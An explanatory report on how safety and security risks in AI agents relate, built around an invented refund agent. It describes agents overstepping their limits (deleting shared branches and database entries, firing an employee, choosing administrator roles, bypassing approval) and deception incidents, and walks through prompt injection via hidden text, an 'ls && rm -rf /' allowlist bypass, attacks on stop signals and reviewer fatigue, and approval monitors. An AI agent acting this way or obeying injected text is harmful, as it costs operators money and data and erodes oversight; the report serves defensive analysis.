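# Safety and security risks in AI agents: how they relate and how they are monitored

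## What AI agents are and what safety and security mean for them

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and chooses again. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent with access to a mailbox and a payment system can send emails and make payments. Companies use agents to write software, do research and deal with customers, often without a person approving each step. The access that makes an agent useful also lets it do damage, either through its own mistakes or because someone deliberately exploits it. The first problem is usually called "safety" and the second "security", but researchers and governments draw the line between them in different places.

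### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text, which other software reads and acts on. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) calls this software and its configuration the "harness". The harness gives the model its context, connects it to tools and tracks the progress of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, calls it "scaffolding". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "harness" slightly more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists three other parts of an agent: the model, the tools, and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach.

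In a typical turn of the loop, the harness assembles a block of text containing the standing instructions, a description of each tool, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this text and outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness checks a tool call against any limits the organisation has set, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and outputs another tool call or a final answer.

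*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run in the notation of reinforcement learning. At each step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t. The full sequence, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1 and so on, is called a trajectory. A chatbot's error usually has no effect outside the conversation until a person acts on it, but each action an agent takes helps determine its next observation, so a small early error can lead to a damaging action later.

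### An agent that gives refunds

An imaginary online retailer uses an agent to answer 10,000 customer emails a day. The agent makes about five tool calls per email, or about 50,000 a day, which is one every 1.7 seconds. It can issue refunds of up to $100 each without human approval.

A customer writes that the kettle she bought for $38 arrived cracked. The harness starts a run, puts her email below the retailer's instructions, and the model makes five calls:

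1. It looks up her order and gets back one kettle, $38, nine days after delivery.
2. It fetches the returns policy, which allows a full refund on damaged goods within 30 days.
3. It searches for earlier refunds to the same customer and finds none.
4. It requests a refund of $38 to the card she paid with. The harness compares the amount with the $100 limit and passes the request to the payment system.
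5. It sends her a reply saying that the money is on its way.

After the fifth result, the model outputs a closing note instead of another tool call, and the run ends. No one at the retailer has seen any of these steps. Only the fourth call moves money, but the decision to make it depends on the three lookups and an email from a stranger. The $100 limit applies to each refund, not to the daily total, so if every email led to one maximum refund, the retailer would pay out $1 million in a day. It is easier to imagine the agent wrongly refunding $100 to one customer in a thousand, with the retailer losing $1,000 a day for some time before noticing.

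Several parties shaped that run. The model developer's training influenced whether the model asks for help or guesses when a request is unclear. The harness maker wrote the loop and its checks. It can be the model developer (as with Anthropic's coding product Claude Code), a software vendor, or the retailer's own engineers. The retailer, as the deploying organisation, chose the tools, wrote the instructions, set the limit, and pays for the refunds. The users, who give the agent work, are the customers who write in and the support staff who can instruct it directly. Third parties never deal with the agent but may bear the consequences, like a man whose home address it pastes into a reply to someone else.

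None of these parties controls the whole system. The retailer cannot retrain the model, and the model developer does not know the retailer's returns policy. Anthropic acknowledges that even a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

### Sorting by cause

A safety risk is the risk that an agent causes harm through error, bad design or misaligned behaviour, with no attacker needed. Behaviour is misaligned when it departs from what the model's developer or user intended and no outside attacker caused it. A security risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses or subverts an agent to gain access or cause harm.

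These definitions divide the field by cause and are close to those in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025). The paper defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or the conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks, so that the system preserves its confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay correct) and availability (the service stays up). Under the paper's definition, a security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary can use.

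Sending a message illustrates the difference between safety and security. Alice sends Bob a text over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if his result doesn't match, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. If Eve alters the text on purpose, she can compute a new checksum to match, so Bob won't detect the change even if noise could have produced the same corrupted text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs to attach a code computed from the text and a secret key that Eve does not have.

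Whether a failure is accidental or deliberate also affects its probability. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, observe that an attacker who controls a route to failure may be able to trigger it every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million. Suppose an odd phrase makes the refund agent pay $100 for no reason, and one email in a million contains it. At 10,000 emails a day, the retailer loses $100 about every hundred days, which is a minor loss. But someone who discovers the phrase can trigger the payment with every email they send. This is why people who work on accidents tend to estimate frequencies, while people who work on attacks look for the worst case. It seems to me the best argument for sorting by cause.

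### Sorting by what needs protection

Qi, Huang and colleagues also distinguish safety from security by what each protects. As they describe its history, safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security work protects the system itself from malicious outsiders. This often gives the same answer as sorting by cause. They also discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own refusals. Critics say these hardly matter because a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb is too naive to endanger anyone. From a security point of view, though, the guardrail was a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a failure whether or not harm follows.

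*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, by Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera (2025), defines safety broadly, as preventing or mitigating unacceptable outcomes to people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial". It defines security as protecting the agent system and its assets against adversarial compromise. It adds authenticity (the parties are who they claim to be) and non-repudiation (records show who did what) to the security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under these definitions, a security failure can cause a safety harm, as when an attacker corrupts an agent's memory and the agent then makes unsafe decisions, but many safety harms involve no attacker.

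They use the broad definition because agents combine many components, and a flaw in one, such as untrusted data entering through a tool, can harm a user at the other end of the system. That is a fair description of agents, but a few pages later they say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, which somewhat undermines the definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction, using "safety" to cover both malicious misuse and malfunctions, and "security" to mean resilience to technical interference. Lin and colleagues object to this kind of usage, citing the report's 2025 edition, because it hides which techniques suit which threat.

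Writers on security have, conversely, extended "security" to cover problems that originate in the agent itself. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, counts the behaviour of uncompromised models as a security risk if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example when models game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives. Stephan Rabanser and four co-authors replied in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information* (2026) that an agent can pose a security risk without being misaligned. In their example, an airline's agent gets the same refund request five times under the same conditions and grants it only three times. They call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently. The survey *LLM agents security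 duality* (2026) likewise has a class of "endogenous" security threats that stem from flaws within the agent.

### Four causes of one bad refund

Suppose the retailer's agent pays out $100 that it should have kept.

The agent may have confused the customer's two orders, refunding a $100 coat when she was writing about a $12 scarf. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this a mistake because the system did not know that its output would lead to harm.

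The behaviour may instead have been misaligned. Suppose the retailer rates the agent by the share of emails that bring no further complaint, and the agent starts refunding anyone who sounds annoyed, entering "item damaged" so that the refund fits the policy. In their joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts describe a comparable case, in which an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime switches off security updates to avoid reboots. They class this as a security risk, along with simple misreadings of what a person wanted.

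Shah and colleagues count a harm as misalignment rather than a mistake if the system causes it knowingly. They admit that their notion of knowing is very expansive and includes an "instinctive" bias picked up in training. I doubt that anyone could apply the test reliably to a single refund. Counts of real failures do not separate mistakes from misalignment either. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) groups roughly 550 incidents with AI coding assistants by what the assistant did, so deleting a needed file counts as a destructive operation whether the assistant misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them. Constraint violations make up 40.4% of the incidents, destructive operations 24.5%, authorisation bypasses 18.3% and deception 15.7%. In the authorisation bypasses, the agents themselves, rather than intruders, got around security protocols or ran commands without the user's approval.

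The third possibility is misuse by an authorised user. A support employee tells the agent to refund a friend's order, and it does, because her account is allowed to give such instructions. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the logs, so it deletes them.

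Finally, an outsider may have subverted the agent. They might have sent an email about a late parcel and added a line, in white text on a white background, to tell the agent that a manager had approved a $100 refund. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly groups the risks in its own products into user misuse, model misbehaviour, and attacks that arrive through files, tools or network content. Some cases are hard to classify under any such scheme. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle is deliberately using the agent for gain, so she is a security risk by the definition above. But she has not overridden any of the agent's instructions, and a human clerk might well have paid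 her too. Qi, Huang and colleagues also mention people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

The table applies four of the definitions to the bad refund. Some entries are inferences, because the definitions were not written with this retailer in mind.

| Cause | Lin and colleagues | Qi, Huang and colleagues, by what needs protection | Ghosh and colleagues | NIST |
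|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Safety | Safety | Safety | Security, if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Misaligned behaviour | Safety | Safety | Safety | Security, on the same condition |
| Misuse by an employee | Security | Safety, unless she breaks a protection | Both | Not among the listed risks |
| Subversion by an outsider | Security | Security failure, then safety harm | Both | Security |

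Everyone counts the hidden text as a security failure, and they disagree only about whether the lost money is also a safety harm. They disagree more about the employee. Lin and colleagues include malicious insiders among their adversaries, so they would treat her fraud as a security matter. (They also use "misuse" for some safety failures, such as a user relying on a model's wrong medical advice.) If the line between safety and security depends on what needs protection, her fraud looks less like a security failure, because she stayed within her permissions and nothing in the system broke.

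Misaligned behaviour is the hardest risk to classify as safety or security. It involves no attacker, so it is a safety problem if risks are classified by cause. But the agent is acting against the interests of the organisation that runs it, from inside and with valid credentials, and security teams see disloyal employees as the same kind of threat. Shah and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted insider in their second line of defence, which borrows access control and monitoring from computer security.

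Different understandings of the word "safety" can leave gaps in regulation. Qi, Huang and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" regulation and assume this includes protection against attacks. The policymakers who respond come from fields such as nuclear power, where safety means preventing accidents, so they write rules that don't cover attacks.

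## How the same weakness leads to accidents and attacks

A confused agent and a hijacked agent can send the retailer's payment system an identical request to refund $100 to a card. The amount is within the limit, so the money goes out. In both cases, something triggers the failure, the agent makes a harmful choice, a permission allows it, and somebody loses money. The only difference is the trigger, which is a muddled email about two orders in one case and the hidden white text in the other.

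*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, presents such paths as a graph. Each node is a stage in the agent's work, and each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and any condition it depends on. For example, a web page the attacker controls leads the model to output a harmful command, a tool runs the command, and a system file changes. A defence cuts one of the arrows. The graph was drawn for attacks, but everything after the first arrow would be the same if an honest misunderstanding, rather than a hostile page, led to the command.

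A flaw in AutoGPT, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer, could lead to both accidents and attacks. AutoGPT checked only the first word of each command against a list of permitted commands. The line "ls && rm -rf /" starts with a harmless command that lists files, then tries to delete everything on the disk. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, point out that an attacker could plant text that leads the model to write such a line, and that the model could also chain commands on its own during a complicated task. They recommend checking the whole line, which would catch the harmful command in either case.

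The researchers also studied four other AutoGPT flaws, and object that all the patches limit the consequences of prompt injection without preventing it. This is a fair criticism of AutoGPT's security. But a filter for hostile web text does not stop a bad command that the model generates on its own, while a check after the command is generated protects against both injected commands and the model's own mistakes.

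A model's mistake can also give attackers a way in. Models that write code occasionally recommend software packages that don't exist, and they tend to invent the same names repeatedly. Attackers register those names and publish malicious code under them, so an installation that would have failed can instead lead to a break-in.

Permissions limit the loss from both accidents and attacks, but each permission limits only the actions it covers. The $100 limit doesn't restrict the retailer's order lookup. If the agent can look up every customer's orders, it can reveal any customer's address, either by mistake or because a stranger told it to.

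### Average losses and worst cases

Accidents follow a distribution, so the retailer can estimate what they cost:

expected loss = tasks × error rate × average harm

Suppose the agent wrongly grants a refund on 0.1% of emails, and the average bad refund is $40. (All the retailer's figures are invented.) At 10,000 emails a day, that is an average of ten bad refunds a day, costing $400. If the errors are independent, the daily count will usually fall between four and 16, so the retailer can budget for them. But errors aren't always independent. If someone mistypes the returns window as 300 days, the agent will get every late return wrong until somebody notices.

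If a fraudster finds wording that works 60% of the time and sends it in 500 emails, asking for the $100 maximum each time, the loss is 500 × 0.6 × $100 = $30,000 in a day. The formula looks the same, but the attacker now chooses the number of tasks, the wording and the amount. The agent's ordinary error rate would have to rise from 0.1% to 7.5% to cause the same loss. Even if the wording worked only 0.8% of the time, the 500 emails would cost as much as a normal day's errors.

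Errors can still cost the retailer more than attacks. They happen every day and add up to $30,000 in 75 days, as much as one such attack, so the retailer loses more to errors if attacks come less than once every 75 days. The retailer can measure its error rate by checking a sample of refunds, but the frequency of attacks is harder to estimate because it depends on who has discovered the weakness and whom they have told.

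A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent resists attack, because customers hardly ever write the one-in-a-million phrase, but an attacker searches for it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people searched in this way, planting text in emails, files and web pages that agents would read, across 41 scenarios and 13 models. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

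The half-percent success rate understates the risk because it includes all the failures of people who were still searching for a text that worked. It amounts to one success per 200 attempts, and 200 strange emails would hardly stand out among the retailer's 10,000. Once an attacker finds a text that works, the risk depends on how often it works again. For every model, the number of successes also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. Capability was only weakly correlated with robustness, so a retailer can't assume that a model that makes fewer mistakes will be harder to hijack.

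The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on the success rate of single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

Even an attacker without much skill can succeed by repeating attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that rate. They probably weren't independent, with some attacks succeeding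 almost at once and others failing however often the testers repeated them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. My invented 60% would be far too pessimistic for an agent with defences like these. Still, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so the rate they achieve could be higher. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches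 it, and to rely on no single safeguard. This advice still seems right for an agent that can spend money.

### Seven design choices

These weaknesses come from particular parts of an agent. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed 128 papers on agent security, describe an agent by seven design choices, each ranging from least to most flexible. They link each choice to particular risks and argue that more flexibility generally means more risk. The last two columns of the table are my own examples involving the retailer.

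| Design choice | Least to most flexible | What it mainly affects | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No outside data to any outside data | Ways in for bad input | A mistyped order number leads to the wrong order | Hidden text in an email demands a refund |
| Memory | None to memory kept across sessions | Ways in for bad input | The agent recalls an expired holiday returns policy | A planted memory says that one customer is always owed money |
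| Tools | None to arbitrary tools | Ways in for bad input | A tracking tool returns the wrong delivery date | A fake tracking tool returns instructions |
| Workflow | Simple chat to steps chosen by the model | Wrong instructions followed, uncontrolled data flow, model mistakes | The agent forgets to check for earlier refunds | An email talks the agent out of checking |
| Access to sensitive data | None to any | Severity of the harm | The agent pastes the wrong address into a reply | A stranger coaxes out a customer's address |
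| Actions | Text replies to changes in outside systems | Severity of the harm | The agent refunds the coat instead of the scarf | The agent refunds an order that a fraudster chose |
| User interface | Plain text to interactive web pages | Severity of the harm | A link preview sets off a one-click cancellation | A link preview sends customer data to an attacker |

Kim and colleagues use "severity" to mean how bad the result can be in terms of leaked private data, unauthorised or unintended changes, and wasted resources. Their groups roughly match the causal path from trigger to harm. Inputs, memory and tools determine what can trigger a failure, the workflow shapes the agent's choice, and the remaining three determine how much harm that choice can do. Restricting the agent's access or actions therefore limits the harm whether the trigger is accidental or malicious.

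The mapping is based on argument rather than measurement, so it doesn't estimate, for example, how much risk persistent memory adds or whether memory is riskier than an extra tool. I also don't think its general rule, that flexibility adds risk, works equally well for accidents. An agent that can't look up earlier refunds exposes less data to an attacker, but it will also refund some customers twice. Taking away the returns policy would remove one document that somebody could tamper with, but the agent would then have to guess the rules. An agent needs the right information to avoid accidents, and sometimes that means giving it more access.

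### Two classifications

In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), it came from the company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, and from interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy defines a security failure as a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity in the agent system, and a safety failure as one that affects the responsible use of AI, often by harming users or society, as when some users get worse service than others. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems.

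*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failure modes, 16 under security and 11 under safety. It defines the two categories by the kind of harm, so some security failures need no attacker. In one example, listed under "excessive agency", a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent has full access to the personnel system and dismisses the employee without asking anyone.

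But the white paper doesn't apply its definitions consistently. It describes a database agent that is running out of storage and deletes all existing entries to make room for new ones. This is a loss of integrity and availability, yet the paper lists it under safety. In both this case and that of the dismissed employee, the agent had too much access and too little direction, but the two cases are in different columns, so someone who read only one column would see only part of the problem.

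Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes that June:

- compromised plugins, prompt templates and other components;
- instructions that seem to fit the task but quietly redirect the agent's goal;
- agents that gain access by making false claims to other agents;
- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen;
- data planted early in a session to bias later steps;
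- abuse of the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) and similar plugin systems;
- disclosure of the agent's internal workings.

All seven are attacks or help attackers. This partly reflects real changes, such as the spread of agents that operate graphical interfaces. But the evidence came largely from a year of red teaming. Red teamers act as attackers, so they will mostly find attacks and are unlikely to discover a new kind of honest misunderstanding, which would turn up in ordinary use.

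Ghosh and colleagues define safety broadly enough to include harm from attacks. They classify risks by impact and by where they arise (in tools, the model, memory or the whole system). Their categories often cover both accidents and attacks. For example, passing the wrong inputs to a tool is a single risk, whether it is "malicious or accidental". I find this more useful than Microsoft's columns for someone building an agent, because checking the inputs before the tool runs is often the remedy in both cases. Their impact ratings are less convincing. They rate prompt injection as low-impact in one table, but in another they rate tool misuse, including misuse through prompt injection, as high-severity.

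The researchers tested the framework on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes reports in a fixed sequence of steps. They wrote 22 attack scenarios, such as getting a phishing link or false financial figures into a report. Each scenario had 21 attacks, and they ran each attack five times, for 2,310 runs. Some attacks came in the user's request. For the rest, they inserted hostile text into the search results, so the scores for those attacks apply only when the agent has already found the poisoned document. They scored the output at three stages, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success), often using another language model as the judge. On a sample of 99 reports, the model's score matched a human's 76.8% of the time.

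Attacks hidden in search results weakened as the agent revised its report, with their average score falling from 0.38 to 0.17, but attacks in the user's request did not weaken (0.42 to 0.44). The researchers then added an instruction to the final stage to leave out links and text unrelated to the topic, and tested it on scenarios where the agent had done badly. The average score fell by about half, but in every scenario at least one attack still succeeded completely. A retailer that looked only at the average would therefore overestimate its protection against an attacker who kept trying.

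The study provides much less evidence about accidents. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on adversarial misuse and that the assistant's tools were read-only, which limited the possible damage. They also released 10,796 traces of the agent's runs, of which they classify only 400 as benign. The rest are attacks, even in the half of the dataset labelled "safety", where users ask for harmful content. The framework is meant to cover both accidents and attacks, but this dataset cannot be used to estimate the error rate in the formula above.

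### When controls conflict

A control that reduces accidents can make attacks easier. In a test by Bryan and colleagues, an email assistant running on GPT-4o could decide what to remember. The researchers sent it an email asking it to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address, and then sent ten ordinary emails on that subject. It forwarded four of them and missed the other six because it didn't check its memory. When the researchers changed its instructions to encourage it to search its memory before replying, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Ten emails is a small test, but the mechanism is clear enough. In ordinary use, the same instruction would help the assistant remember what its user had told it.

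Detailed logs create a similar problem. Kim and colleagues note that more detailed logs make harmful behaviour easier to detect but expose more private data. To find out why the refund agent refunded a coat instead of a scarf, the retailer needs the customer's email, the order history and the agent's intermediate steps. If it keeps all of this for 10,000 emails a day, a thief who copies the logs gets the customers' data without having to trick the agent.

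Openness about how an agent works can also help attackers. Customers might reasonably want to know which refunds need human approval, but a fraudster could use the same information to avoid review. In many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's red team, the testers first had to extract details of the system's design or capabilities, which they could often get just by asking.

Human approval is probably a good defence against both risks when a person has only a few large payments to check, but it works less well when there are many requests. If 3,000 emails a day end in a refund and a person spends ten seconds on each, the reviewing takes more than eight hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. An attacker can make this worse by flooding the reviewer with requests. Microsoft reports that its testers' most consistently successful attack was to bypass human approval,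 partly through this kind of fatigue.

Conflicts also run in the other direction. A filter that blocks every email mentioning a manager's approval would stop the white-text attack, but it would also block messages from customers whose refund a manager really had approved. Two defences can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues give the example of a text-cleaning filter that removes safety instructions a later check relies on.

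Attackers can also target an emergency stop. Bryan and colleagues describe a system that shuts down the run when an agent's output ends with the word "STOP". An attacker only has to write a prompt that makes the agent end with that word. The retailer could prevent this by accepting stop commands only from authenticated staff, through a channel that never carries the model's text. But it might also want refunds to halt automatically when the hourly total reaches twice its usual level, to limit the damage from a mistyped policy or a successful fraud. Anyone who could generate enough refund requests could then block refunds for everybody else, even without stealing any money.

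## Permissions and delegated authority

An agent's permissions are what the systems around it allow it to read or change, whatever anyone has told it to do. For example, a $100 limit on each refund works when software outside the model enforces it. If the limit were only in the agent's instructions, the model could misread it, or a customer could persuade the model to ignore it.

### From identity to action

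The refund agent gets its authority in four steps:

1. The retailer registers the agent in its directory of accounts, so that other systems can tell it apart from the staff and from other programs.
2. The harness proves to a login service that it is running this agent and receives a credential. This is usually an access token, a string of characters that other software accepts as proof of identity for a limited time.
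3. The model outputs a request to refund $38. The harness attaches the token and sends the request to the payment system.
4. The payment system checks that the token is genuine and current, looks up what it allows, and pays or refuses.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe the principles behind the last step in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), comparing it to a guard at a door who matches something he knows against something the visitor holds. They recommend checking every request and are wary of systems that reuse an earlier answer. If the retailer withdraws the agent's right to issue refunds, a payment system that relies on a saved approval will keep paying them. They also recommend refusing any action that isn't explicitly permitted, because a mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate and soon draws a complaint, while a mistake in a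 list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Four ways to give an agent access

Suppose a support manager called Dana sets up the refund agent. She could let it use her own login, which would let it do everything she can, including edit staff records and read her mailbox. She could give it an account that a reporting script and a parcel tracker already share, which has every permission any of the programs needs. She could ask for an account that only the agent uses, with permission to look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. Or the harness could request a new token for each email that covers one order, allows one refund up to the price paid, and expires after ten minutes.

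| Model | What an error could do | What an attacker could do | Whom the log identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's full access | Change or delete anything Dana can | The same, and read her mailbox | Dana, even if the agent acted |
| Shared service account | Damage data that belongs to the other programs | Steal the credential from the weakest program and issue refunds | The account, but not which program used it |
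| Agent's own identity | Refund the wrong order or reveal any customer's address | Issue refunds and look up customers until someone stops the agent | The agent |
| Short-lived access to one task | Refund the wrong amount on one order | Get one refund and one customer's details per token | The agent, the task and whoever authorised it |

Saltzer and Schroeder define the account that receives permissions as the "unit of accountability", which explains the last column. If several programs share an account, someone reading the log can't tell which one acted. Even so, Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives by a company that sells identity software, describes organisations relying on shared credentials with broad permissions. Giving the agent its own account also makes it easier to stop, because the retailer can disable that account without locking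 Dana out or breaking the parcel tracker.

Limiting an agent's access to one task is the most effective way to contain a single error, but it takes more work to build and handles unexpected cases poorly, such as a customer writing about two orders. The limit also applies to each run separately, so a fraudster who sends 500 emails gets 500 valid tokens. If the harness requests a token for whatever order number the model finds in an email, a stranger can access any order by putting its number in an email.

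### The confused deputy

The stranger in that example is exploiting a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something its user has no right to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there turned users' source code into runnable programs and kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the company lost its billing information.

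Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm, and the result would have been the same either way. He argues that the compiler acted on authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Hardy's remedy is a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises the holder to use it. The compiler would hold one ticket for its statistics file and the user would supply another for the output, so a user without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

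The refund agent also acts for both the retailer and its customers. Suppose a stranger writes to ask where order 7713 is going. The stranger can't see that order on the retailer's website, but the agent can look it up and might reply with the address. As Alan Karp explains on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, a service that has only its own credential needs permission to read anything a user might name. The retailer could instead make the order lookup require proof that the customer has logged in, and return only that customer's orders. The agent would then inherit the customer's access, which is a good idea for order lookups, although it was a bad one in Dana's case.

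Limiting an agent to the permissions of the user it serves doesn't help when a retailer's agent handles refunds, because customers have no authority over the retailer's money. The agent has to issue refunds on the retailer's authority, often based on what a customer tells it.

### Least privilege and spending limits

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Security specialists now use the principle mainly against intruders, but Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that it primarily limits the damage from "an accident or error". The principle applies to the amount the refund agent can spend as well as to its right to issue refunds.

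A daily limit of $5,000 would cut the agent's maximum loss from $1 million a day to $5,000, whether the cause is a mistyped returns policy or a fraudster. The $30,000 fraud described earlier would cost at most $5,000. Ordinary errors would still cost $400 a day.

Genuine refunds also count towards the limit. If 3,000 emails a day lead to refunds averaging $40, the retailer owes its customers $120,000 a day and would reach a $5,000 limit in an hour. It could solve this by applying the limit only to refunds that depend on the customer's word. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege, in which an action needs two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough. A warehouse scan of the returned item could serve as the second key if the agent can't edit the warehouse's records. The $5,000 would then cover cases like the cracked kettle,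 where nobody wants the item sent back. That allows 125 refunds a day at $40 each, and a person could review any beyond that.

The payment system should keep the running total of refunds. If the retailer runs 20 copies of the agent and each applies the $5,000 daily limit only to its own refunds, together they can refund $100,000 a day. Even a limit on the combined total only slows the loss, since a fraudster who took the full $5,000 every day would have $150,000 after a month.

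### Accidents with too much access

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some entries from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern, though the user may have wanted to delete only local copies. In another, the agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and in a third it tried to alter a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager model that took initiative its user hadn't intended.

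Later near misses could have done more damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the agent, during a long session, tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software on a cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In another session, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check stopped both actions. These examples show that the agent could attempt actions far beyond what its task required, but not how often this happens, because Anthropic chose them to explain a product. A credential limited to the agent's own jobs would have protected everyone else's even if the check had failed.

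### Why people approve by habit

An organisation can also require a person to approve each risky action. Claude Code originally required approval before running commands or changing files, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But when the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

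Anthropic also tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, as one would expect if approval becomes a habit. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so developers at work might be more careful, but probably not enough to make up for such a low refusal rate.

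OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has the same problem. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI attribute it to a lack of expertise as well as fatigue, and add that frequent interruptions lead users to switch off the checks. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were similarly broad.

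The retailer could run a version of Anthropic's test on its own staff by slipping known bad refunds into the approval queue and counting how many they reject. It could also show them the order and the customer's earlier refunds, since few people will investigate a bare request to approve $100.

### Automated approval

Both companies now offer a second model that approves actions in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic began making its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans.

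Auto mode immediately allows actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A classifier model decides whether to allow or block each of the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so neither the agent's arguments nor text on a hostile web page can influence it directly. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

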